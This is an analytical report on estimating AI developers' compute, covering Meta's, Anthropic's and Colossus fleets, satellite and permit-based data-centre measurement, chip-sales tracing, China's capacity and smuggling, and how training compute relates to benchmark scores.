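Epoch AI's estimate for Meta follows the same steps. Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e at the end of 2025, and about 74 percent of that, or 1.72 million, was running. Epoch AI assigns 52 percent of the running chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops Meta's most advanced models, and adds a small amount of rented compute. The result is about 1 million H100e. Most of the uncertainty comes from Meta Superintelligence Labs' share, which could be anywhere from 33 to 81 percent.

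Most of Meta's remaining AI chips run the recommender systems that select posts and advertisements for its social networks. In early 2025 Meta announced that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. This seems to limit the laboratory's share only loosely, because core business also includes spending that has nothing to do with AI. If 51 percent of capital spending went to the core business and 30 percent of the total was for things other than AI, recommender systems might have received only 21 percent of the total, or 30 percent of the AI spending, leaving 70 percent for the laboratory. "Most" could also have meant 80 percent, which would have left the laboratory much less.

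Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the laboratory "by far the greatest compute per researcher". To convert this into a total, we would need the number of researchers, and Meta has not said whom it counts as a researcher. The promise might also cover only the chips researchers use for their own experiments, not those used for the largest training runs.

The announcement of a specific cluster was more useful. In late 2024 Meta built one with 100,000 H100s to train its leading models. This was about 15 percent of the AI compute Meta owned, so it gives a rough minimum for the laboratory's share that year. But announcing a cluster does not commit a company to using all of it for one purpose. The largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025 used only 32,000 H100s.

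Epoch AI had to rely on outside opinion for the upper part of the range. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed that recommender systems used 50 to 60 percent of Meta's chips, and SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the year's additions to the laboratory. Epoch AI calls its estimate of the share rough and "vibe-sy".

Meta's rental contracts show that signed agreements can overstate present capacity. By the end of 2025, Meta had reportedly agreed to deals worth $7 to $8 billion a year, including a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave worth about $2.3 billion a year. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had revenue of about $2 billion, and only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than a tenth of it. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most $200 million a quarter, or about a third of the contract's full rate. Epoch AI gives a 25 percent chance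 that none of Meta's rented compute was running at the end of 2025.

### Anthropic and its rival's memo

The only figure for Anthropic's power at the end of 2025 is the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo to its investors. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so Nvidia's sales mix cannot be used to convert that power to H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at about 754 H100e per megawatt, made up roughly half of the fleet by power. It puts the Nvidia and Google chips in the other half at 977 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying the average of 865 by a central estimate of 1,377 megawatts gives 1.19 million H100e.

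The estimate depends less on the chip mix than on the memo's power figure. Raising Trainium2's share from 20 to 80 percent would lower the estimate by only 15 percent. Across Epoch AI's power range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, the estimate rises almost in proportion, from about 0.86 million to 1.64 million H100e.

The memo implies that Anthropic had about 74 percent of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion in 2025 was 42 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that the gap could reflect Anthropic's late growth, its cheaper or less efficient chips, or differences in the two companies' accounting.

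Figures from Anthropic's share prospectus can be used to test the idea of late growth. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), on the commentary site Freedom Bunker, relays a total of $7.3 billion for 2025 from a leaked draft. If that is right, Anthropic spent about $5 billion in the second half of 2025, more than twice as much as in the first.

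This made Anthropic's bill for the year a poor guide to its size in December. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. That leaves about $3.35 billion for the first quarter, or $13.4 billion a year, and its rate at the end of December was probably no higher. OpenAI's spending was also rising, and if it grew steadily at the 2.4-fold rate of the annual totals, it had reached about $24 billion a year by then. Anthropic would have been spending about 55 percent as much as OpenAI, which closes only part of the gap.

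Less efficient chips explain a little more of the difference. Anthropic got slightly less compute from each megawatt, so with 74 percent of OpenAI's power it had about 68 percent of OpenAI's compute. The remaining difference would disappear if Anthropic paid about a fifth less than OpenAI per H100e-hour. This is plausible because much of Anthropic's fleet consisted of cheaper Amazon and Google chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's latest chip costs 44 percent less per hour to own and run than a GB200, which has similar speed, though it isn't clear how much of such savings cloud companies pass on to customers.

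The best-known accounting difference is that Anthropic's bill, unlike OpenAI's, includes the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models. Those chips were roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute, so excluding them would make its bill an even smaller share of OpenAI's.

Evidence from specific sites also supports the higher figure. If Anthropic had 42 percent of OpenAI's compute, it would have had about 730,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was getting 500,000 to 700,000 from two Amazon campuses alone, although it is less certain that Anthropic was the second campus's only user. A total of 730,000 would leave little room for the many other chips Anthropic rented from Google and Amazon. OpenAI's estimate of its rival therefore seems roughly right, but it became credible only when other evidence supported it.

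The prospectus also supports Epoch AI's estimate, calculated from press reports, that Anthropic was spending at a rate of $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. The figure for the first half of 2025 is equivalent to $4.66 billion a year, which is consistent with spending that started at an annual rate of about $3.6 billion and kept rising.

### How far to trust each kind of figure

Anthropic filed the latest version of its prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 17 November. Its spending figures are more trustworthy than those in a press report or a rival's memo, because a company that misstates its finances in a prospectus risks legal liability. But according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic gave neither its capacity in gigawatts nor the proportion of each type of chip it uses.

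The most widely reported numbers were for future compute. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reported in September that Anthropic had commitments of $518 billion, and Freedom Bunker, using a later draft, reported more than $600 billion. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave a lower total from the published filing. Tom's Hardware added up the deals it could find and got about $800 billion. These totals differ in what they include, as did the various strength figures for the German army.

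| What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure costs, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion |
| Minimum purchases under contract at the end of June 2026, without equipment leases | $265.6 billion |
| Leases signed by the end of June 2026 but not yet started | $321.4 billion |
| Future compute, including $125–150 billion of capacity reserved for 2028–31 | $542–567 billion |
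| Named deals, counting minimums, maximums and estimates together | $782–807 billion |

The lease figure comes from *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). None of the large amounts measures compute in use, and adding them together could count some deals more than once. The contracts also bind Anthropic to different degrees. Anthropic generally has to pay Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its deal with SpaceXAI could be worth $120.5 billion, but Anthropic can cancel it on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027. A signed contract is evidence of the compute a developer may have in a few years, and a minimum payment is better evidence than a maximum value.

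The same caution applies to announced gigawatts. The campus described in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) would have more than five times the total capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Past spending is firmer evidence, but it has become harder to convert into a number of chips. Epoch AI assumes that Meta paid $1.20 to $1.50 per H100e-hour under its 2025 contracts. Google has since agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, probably about 280,000 H100e, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour. The $5.6 billion that Anthropic spent in the second quarter of 2026 would pay for an average of 1.7 million H100e at $1.50, but only 570,000 at $4.50. Anthropic paid a mixture of prices, because it had long-term contracts and also rented expensive capacity at short notice. Applying the 2025 price to its whole 2026 bill would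 probably overestimate its compute.

A developer's statement of how much power it was using on a given date is a good starting point, especially if the developer defines the figure. SpaceX's quarterly reports give a "nameplate compute draw", which was 1.4 gigawatts on 30 June 2026. Heffernan, in *SpaceX*, describes this as the number of installed chips multiplied by their power draw. The definition makes the figure less ambiguous than OpenAI's, but it doesn't specify who uses the chips. Anthropic rents part of that capacity, so adding the rented part to both companies' totals would count those chips twice.

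OpenAI may soon provide another check on its figures. *OpenAI оплатит электричество своих дата-центров* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the company has made a voluntary promise to publish its data centres' water and electricity use. A site that used 876 gigawatt-hours in a year would have drawn 100 megawatts on average, including any cooling on the same meter. Its peak capacity could be much higher if the chips were often idle, so an analyst would still have to estimate how heavily OpenAI used them.

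Converting OpenAI's power into compute will also become harder as it uses more chips from makers other than Nvidia. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reported in November 2026 that OpenAI would rent 457 megawatts of AMD chips. OpenAI will get first access in the first half of 2027 and the full amount in early 2028, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*. OpenAI is also developing its own hardware, Jalapeño, and announced the first measured results in August (Friar, 2026, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*). Nvidia's sales mix will then no longer describe OpenAI's fleet, so analysts will need to know which chips OpenAI is using as well as how many gigawatts.

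## Checking compute from outside through imagery, power and chip sales

Most of the estimates for OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic started from something a company had said, and outsiders can test such statements in two ways. They can estimate from overhead images how much computing equipment each data centre could cool and power, or they can start from chip makers' revenue and trace who bought the chips. Images show where compute is and roughly when it started running. Sales figures also cover chips in buildings that nobody has found, but they don't show where the chips are or whether they are switched on.

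### From cooling fans to megawatts

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of data centres distinguishes a large AI site from a warehouse by its cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators beside the building and an electrical substation nearby. In China a building often hides the substation, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

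Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are too coarse to show fans, but they are frequent enough to date land clearing and new roofs. To see the equipment, analysts buy images with a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel or better. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of similar products. Then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

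where the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. To get facility power, Epoch AI normally multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha. Each tower had two fans 5.5 metres across, and Epoch's model gave a total of 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

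Analysts then divide IT power by the power needed per chip. A satellite image from 8 September 2025 showed 121 chillers at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI judged the chillers enough for about 200 megawatts. At 2,090 watts for each GB200, that is about 96,000 chips, or 242,000 H100e. The owner later said its first cluster had about 110,000 GB200s, or 278,000 H100e. The chiller estimate would have been 13 percent too low, although the owner may have added more chillers before the cluster started running in October.

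Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 200 megawatts, the true value is probably between about 143 and 280 megawatts. Estimates based on a cooling unit's specifications can be off by up to a factor of two, because operators can run the same unit in different ways. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare against, its model's results were 77 to 118 percent of that estimate. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on those same cases, so it may do worse on new sites.

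Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size.

Permits provide a separate check, because American data centres usually need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, which lists the generators' number and capacity. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly install much less, so an analyst who relied on the generators would underestimate those sites' demand. Epoch AI had six sources for the facility power of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

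Few people outside Epoch AI can repeat this work in full. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its own satellite-based model privately, and that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to interpret the images.

### Colossus 1 and its power supply

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. It built its first large data centre, Colossus 1, in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the first 100,000 H100s to 2 September 2024 and puts their IT power at 139 megawatts. Fortune (2024) reported that city utility officials expected the site to draw up to 150 megawatts.

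The grid supplied only 8 megawatts at first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive AI data center gets unlocked*, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional power company, approved 150 megawatts only in early November. Because xAI had brought in mobile generators, an analyst who looked only at the grid connection would have missed more than nine-tenths of the site's capacity. Counting only the chips might have led the analyst to overestimate how many were running. Tom's Hardware credits the November approval with letting all 100,000 run at once, which implies that they could not do so before.

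By 2025 the Colossus site had 150 megawatts of grid power and 150 megawatts of batteries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*. Batteries only store electricity, so the two figures do not add up to a steady supply of 300 megawatts.

In September 2025 Epoch AI lowered its estimates for Colossus 1 from 340 to 268 megawatts and from 276,000 to 209,000 H100 equivalents, after images showed that workers had removed some chillers. It restored the higher figures in November, when it expected a third substation to be powering the building. The chips had probably stayed in place. A site estimate measures how much computing hardware a building can cool and power, which can fall without any chips being removed.

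Anthropic has since rented all of Colossus 1. In May 2026 it said the site had more than 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 chips, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 340 megawatts and the 230,000 chips reported earlier.

### Announcements and observations at Colossus 2

The table compares what Musk and SpaceX said about Colossus 2 with the readings in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). The figures marked "filing" come from SpaceX's prospectus for its June 2026 share offering, and Epoch AI matched them to dates.

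| Date | Musk or SpaceX | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 GB200s, 210 MW (filing) | 239 MW |
| January 2026 | 1 GW reached, 1.5 GW by April (Musk) | 239 MW in use; cooling for about 350 MW |
| April 2026 | Another 110,000 chips, 220 MW (filing) | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | At least 220,000 more chips, over 400 MW (filing) | 946 MW |

On 19 January, Musk claimed that xAI's Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt of capacity. Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer* gives about 550,000 chips for the first gigawatt. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch AI responded with a satellite image showing only about 350 megawatts of cooling.

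Error in the method alone can't explain the gap. An error of a factor of 1.4 would raise the estimate from 350 megawatts to 490, and a factor of two, about the largest error the product specifications allow, would raise it to 700. If Musk meant facility power, 1 gigawatt would correspond to about 710 megawatts of IT power. His claim would therefore need both that generous definition and an error of about a factor of two.

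Musk's two numbers are consistent, since 550,000 chips would draw a little over 1 gigawatt at the filing's rate of about 1,900 watts per GB200. He may have been describing the stage under construction, or chips the company had bought but not yet installed. Heffernan quotes a post from 25 September 2026, eight months after the gigawatt announcement, in which Musk again gave Colossus 2 a total of 550,000 chips.

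Forecasts based on images were better but also too optimistic. In January, Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 gigawatt by May, but in mid-June it estimated the site's capacity at 946 megawatts. It now expects the site to reach about 1.5 gigawatts in early 2027. Musk had promised that much by April 2026.

The later readings depend heavily on the company's own numbers. Epoch AI took the filing's "compute power" to mean server power, to which it normally adds 14 percent for other computing equipment. The filing's running totals of 210, 430 and 830 megawatts, each multiplied by 1.14, give 239, 490 and 946. Epoch AI used the images to date each stage and check that it was physically possible. In June it estimated that the cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the power plant about 900. Both estimates are below 946, but the gaps are well within the method's error.

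SpaceX's own nameplate figures cover all its sites. The first two figures in the next table come from Bavto (2026), and the third comes from Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion* (2026).

| Quarter | SpaceX's nameplate total | Epoch AI's IT power for Colossus 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 400 MW | 278 MW, then 340 MW from 22 July |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,000 MW | 830 MW on 6 April |
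| Second quarter of 2026 | 1,400 MW | 1,286 MW in mid-June |

The company's figure is higher each time, by 9 percent in the latest quarter. Some excess is expected because a nameplate total includes chips that are installed but not yet running. Musk's January post gave a figure nearly three times what the cooling could support, so investors' reports deserved more trust than announcements on social media. An August 2026 report in Nashville Scene cites Department of Energy data that put data centres in Shelby County, which includes Memphis, at 1,000 megawatts or more. The data confirm the scale but are too imprecise to show whether 1,286 or 1,400 megawatts is more accurate.

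The power supply was harder to estimate from permits. Colossus 2 gets its electricity from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, so an analyst who studied only the Memphis property would miss the power plant. In February 2026 campaigners complained that 27 turbines were running there without permits. The company then obtained a permit for 41 turbines with a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, and in July it reportedly agreed to remove 69 turbines over the next year. Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, notes that the 41 are probably meant for a planned permanent plant. An analyst who relied only on permits would have counted no turbines in February and later would have counted the capacity of an unfinished plant.

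Thermal cameras can show whether a turbine is running, because running turbines emit hot exhaust. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to find out when a data centre starts operating, and its timeline for Colossus 2 draws on both drone imagery and satellite photographs.

The TVA has since connected Colossus 2 to the grid. Musk said this would add almost a gigawatt, but the TVA did not confirm that figure or say how much power was available immediately.

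Site estimates can also become outdated. iXBT's *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026) reported that Epoch AI's figure in early November 2026 was still 1.11 million H100e, which corresponds to 440,000 chips. If Musk's September count of 550,000 chips was right, the site had about 1.39 million H100e. He expected another 220,000 chips to be running a week later. His January claim is a reason to wait for new images before accepting his numbers, but Epoch AI's estimate may well be too low.

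### Following chips from maker to owner

An analyst can estimate how many chips each customer has by dividing a maker's chip revenue by the average price, then splitting the total among customers by share of revenue. If a maker earns $100 billion from chips at an average of $25,000 each, it has sold 4 million. A customer responsible for 20 percent of the revenue appears to have 800,000, but if it paid 10 percent less than the average, it has about 890,000.

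Nvidia publishes its revenue but rarely names its customers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership relies on Nvidia's statements that large cloud companies accounted for about half of its data centre revenue in 2024 and 2025 and on financial analysts' estimates for each company. Bloomberg analysts put Microsoft at 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue. Data centres brought in about 88 percent of that total, so Microsoft's share of data centre revenue was about 21 percent.

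Epoch AI then tests the shares against other evidence. Analysts put Meta's share at about 11 percent in 2024. Meta had said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year, about an eighth of the estimated 2.7 million sold, but never confirmed that it did. In 2025 Meta's capital spending grew so fast that, at a constant 11 percent share, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of it. This seemed unlikely while Meta was expanding its AI work, so Epoch AI raised its estimate to about 13 percent.

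Epoch AI's estimate of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 has an error range of about 15 to 17 percent either way. Epoch AI is less certain about Oracle, which analysts have covered less, and it has no full breakdown of the buyers it groups as "Other". Nvidia also sells through server makers and distributors, so its invoices may not show who ends up owning the chips.

The sales and site estimates are only partly independent. Epoch AI takes SpaceXAI's fleet from its site data, so the sales estimate cannot confirm the site estimate for Colossus. Epoch AI also often infers which chips a building contains from sales data on who owned which chips three months earlier. If the sales data has the wrong mix of chips, the site's H100e estimate will be wrong too. The megawatts calculated from cooling equipment do not depend on sales data.

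Comparing the totals gives an idea of how much the site search misses. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the sites in its database held 45 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. That implies about 1.2 H100e elsewhere for every one at those sites, with a range of 0.3 to 2.3.

Much of the compute that outside counts miss is not secret. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and many sites smaller than 100 megawatts attract little attention. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Even at a well-studied site, the tenant may be unknown.

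### China's official totals and idle capacity

China sets national compute targets in a different unit. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, cites a goal of 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations a second) of 32-bit arithmetic by 2025. An H100 is rated at about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, so the target equals about 4.5 million H100s. An analyst who overlooked the "32-bit" and divided by the chip's 8-bit speed would get only about 150,000.

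In 2023 China had 633 large data centres and 14 national supercomputing centres, but neither number measures its AI fleet because many of the processors in these centres do ordinary computing. A national total that includes these processors can be correct and still be a poor measure of the capacity for training AI models.

In March 2025 MIT Technology Review relayed Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of newly built AI computing capacity in China was idle. In the Horinger development zone in Inner Mongolia, a reported 76 percent of racks were occupied. These figures measure different things, because an occupied rack can still contain idle chips.

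Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how analysts judge whether a Chinese site is running. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured traces in the image. In March 2026, one building had its cooling towers, but Epoch AI didn't count it because there was no visible water vapour above them and a crane was still over the roof. Epoch AI counted the building in May, when fans were turning and cars were parked outside. By August, it estimated Huawei's part of Horinger at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100 equivalents.

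That is about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2, because Huawei's chips do less computing with the same electricity. Using American rates to estimate Chinese compute from power capacity would therefore greatly overstate it. Chip counts can also mislead. Another Horinger building will reportedly have room for 100,000 newer Huawei chips. Epoch AI reduces this to 76,000 to account for empty racks, and expects the building to add only about 37,000 H100e.

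### DeepSeek's training run and its fleet

The Chinese developer DeepSeek became famous for how cheaply it trained a model. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model described a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and a training run of 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run cost about $5.6 million. With all 2,048 chips working, it would have taken 57 days.

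DeepSeek said this sum left out earlier research and experiments. The sum was also based on renting the chips. Buying the cluster at a hypothetical $30,000 per chip would have cost about $61 million, eleven times the cost of the run.

In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. This estimate is compatible with DeepSeek's claim about the V3 training run, although many people thought the two were contradictory. The run would have used about 4 percent of those chips, and the rest could have been used for experiments, serving users or the hedge fund's work.

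SemiAnalysis thought that about 30,000 of the 50,000 chips were H20s, a slower model that Nvidia made for China, and that the rest were H100s and H800s. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's 8-bit speed, so the whole fleet comes to roughly 24,500 H100e, which is still twelve times the cluster in the technical report. DeepSeek did not publish an inventory that could confirm this outside estimate.

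Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript on DeepSeek's infrastructure and a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Analysts can't compare Meituan's chip count with DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s without knowing which chips Meituan used and for how long.

### Smuggled chips and Huawei's output

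American export controls restrict which chips Nvidia may sell to China, but smugglers have brought in others. A 2025 study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If all of these were H100s, the median would exceed Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's whole Horinger site. The low end would be a minor addition to China's supply.

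Epoch AI's ownership estimates do not explicitly model smuggled chips. Nvidia still earned revenue from them, so the world total can be right while the estimate for China is too low. The missing chips would normally be counted under "Other". Official sales figures also do not establish where chips will run. Nvidia said it sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter ending July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but it sold about $650 million worth to a customer elsewhere.

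Satellite images would probably not fill this gap. Smuggled chips can go into small or rented data centres that nobody is watching. At a large site, an analyst who wrongly assumed that the chips were Huawei's would underestimate the compute. A 170-megawatt building full of GB200s would have about 2.5 times as much compute as Horinger.

Estimates of Huawei's own chip production depend on how much high-bandwidth memory it can get, since every advanced AI chip needs this fast memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much compute from each gigabyte, which puts Huawei's output at about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's. For 2028, it estimates that Nvidia has 11 times as much memory and gets 9 times as much compute per gigabyte, which puts Huawei at about 1 percent. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply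 that year, it would have eleven times as much memory, and its output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. It also estimates that 3 million imported H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. A Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. This could be partly true of supply for particular Chinese customers even if total output is small, but if he meant that China can match Nvidia, the claim is hard to reconcile with the American estimates.

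Those estimates would be too low if Huawei had larger stocks of foreign memory than analysts know about. They could also overstate how useful its chips are, because they compare theoretical speeds. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

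## How well compute predicts what a developer's models can do

Even an accurate count of a developer's chips is not enough to determine how good its models are. Their quality also depends on how many of the chips the developer uses to train a model, how long it runs them and how much performance its methods get from each operation.

### How a fleet is divided

Besides inference, a developer uses its chips for research and development (R&D). This covers the final training runs of released models, the experiments that precede them, generating synthetic training data, and training models that are never released.

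Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, so R&D took about 74 percent of the total. The figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the last quarter was a forecast. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses a projection of about $9 billion in R&D compute for 2025, or 55 percent of OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill, which is a roughly even split.

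Final training runs take a small part of R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put them at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, or about $480 million. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Their final runs took an estimated 22.6 and 12.3 percent of it, respectively. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed than of the spending.

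A single training run can still occupy much of a fleet while it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably starting in May 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 384,000 a year later, so it had perhaps 200,000 in mid-2024. The run would have used between a fifth and a half of them. An analyst who used the yearly share of spending to limit the estimated size of a run would have set the limit much too low.

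### From chips to training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

C = N × P × U × T

where N is the number of chips, P is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, U is utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves) and T is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. For 100,000 H100s at 35 percent utilisation over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds,

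C = 100,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶

The same chips perform about 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations at 20 percent utilisation over 60 days. Knowing only the number of chips therefore leaves the number of operations uncertain by a factor of 2.6 in this example.

Utilisation also depends on the kind of training. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training on H800s, but much less for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from how well they score. As developers do more reinforcement learning, the same fleet performs fewer operations.

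The H100e unit uses 8-bit speed, which is twice the 16-bit speed. An analyst can easily get double the correct result by putting the 8-bit speed into the formula for a run that used 16-bit arithmetic.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model for 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same 16-bit peak as H100s. Running at that peak throughout, the chips would have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI puts the model's training compute at 3.3 × 10²⁴, so utilisation was about 33 percent.

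Analysts who don't know which chips a developer used can estimate training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By that formula, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would have needed about 15.6 trillion tokens.

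Analysts can use the chip formula to catch bad estimates. Mertens and colleagues use an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations for GPT-4.5, while Epoch AI gives 3.8 × 10²⁶. At the top of Epoch AI's range, 100,000 H100s running for 165 days at perfect utilisation would perform only 1.4 × 10²⁷ 16-bit operations. The higher estimate is very hard to believe unless the cluster was several times larger than Epoch AI thinks.

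### Better models from less compute

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale by combining their scores on many benchmarks (standard tests). The table shows ECI scores beside Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.1 |
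| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |

GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the ECI with about a sixth of the training compute, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 9 points higher with about a ninetieth. Epoch AI calls its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. The uncertainty ranges for the last three ECI scores overlap, so their order is unclear, but all three ranges are entirely above GPT-4.5's.

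Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's result mainly to post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on that first stage, called pre-training, as on post-training. From about September 2024, new methods for training models to reason step by step made extra post-training far more useful. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, the cost of pre-training a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million.

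OpenAI could presumably have done even better by applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training data or spare compute for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from competitors. In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 is a weaker counterexample if "compute" means all the compute used to develop it, including experiments. OpenAI's R&D spending was rising, and Epoch AI thinks this total was probably higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. It is also unclear which compute to include. If a large model writes training data for a small one, the small model's training compute excludes what was used to train the large model and generate the data.

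Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also do better than their compute would suggest. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI comparison had put the gap at three months.

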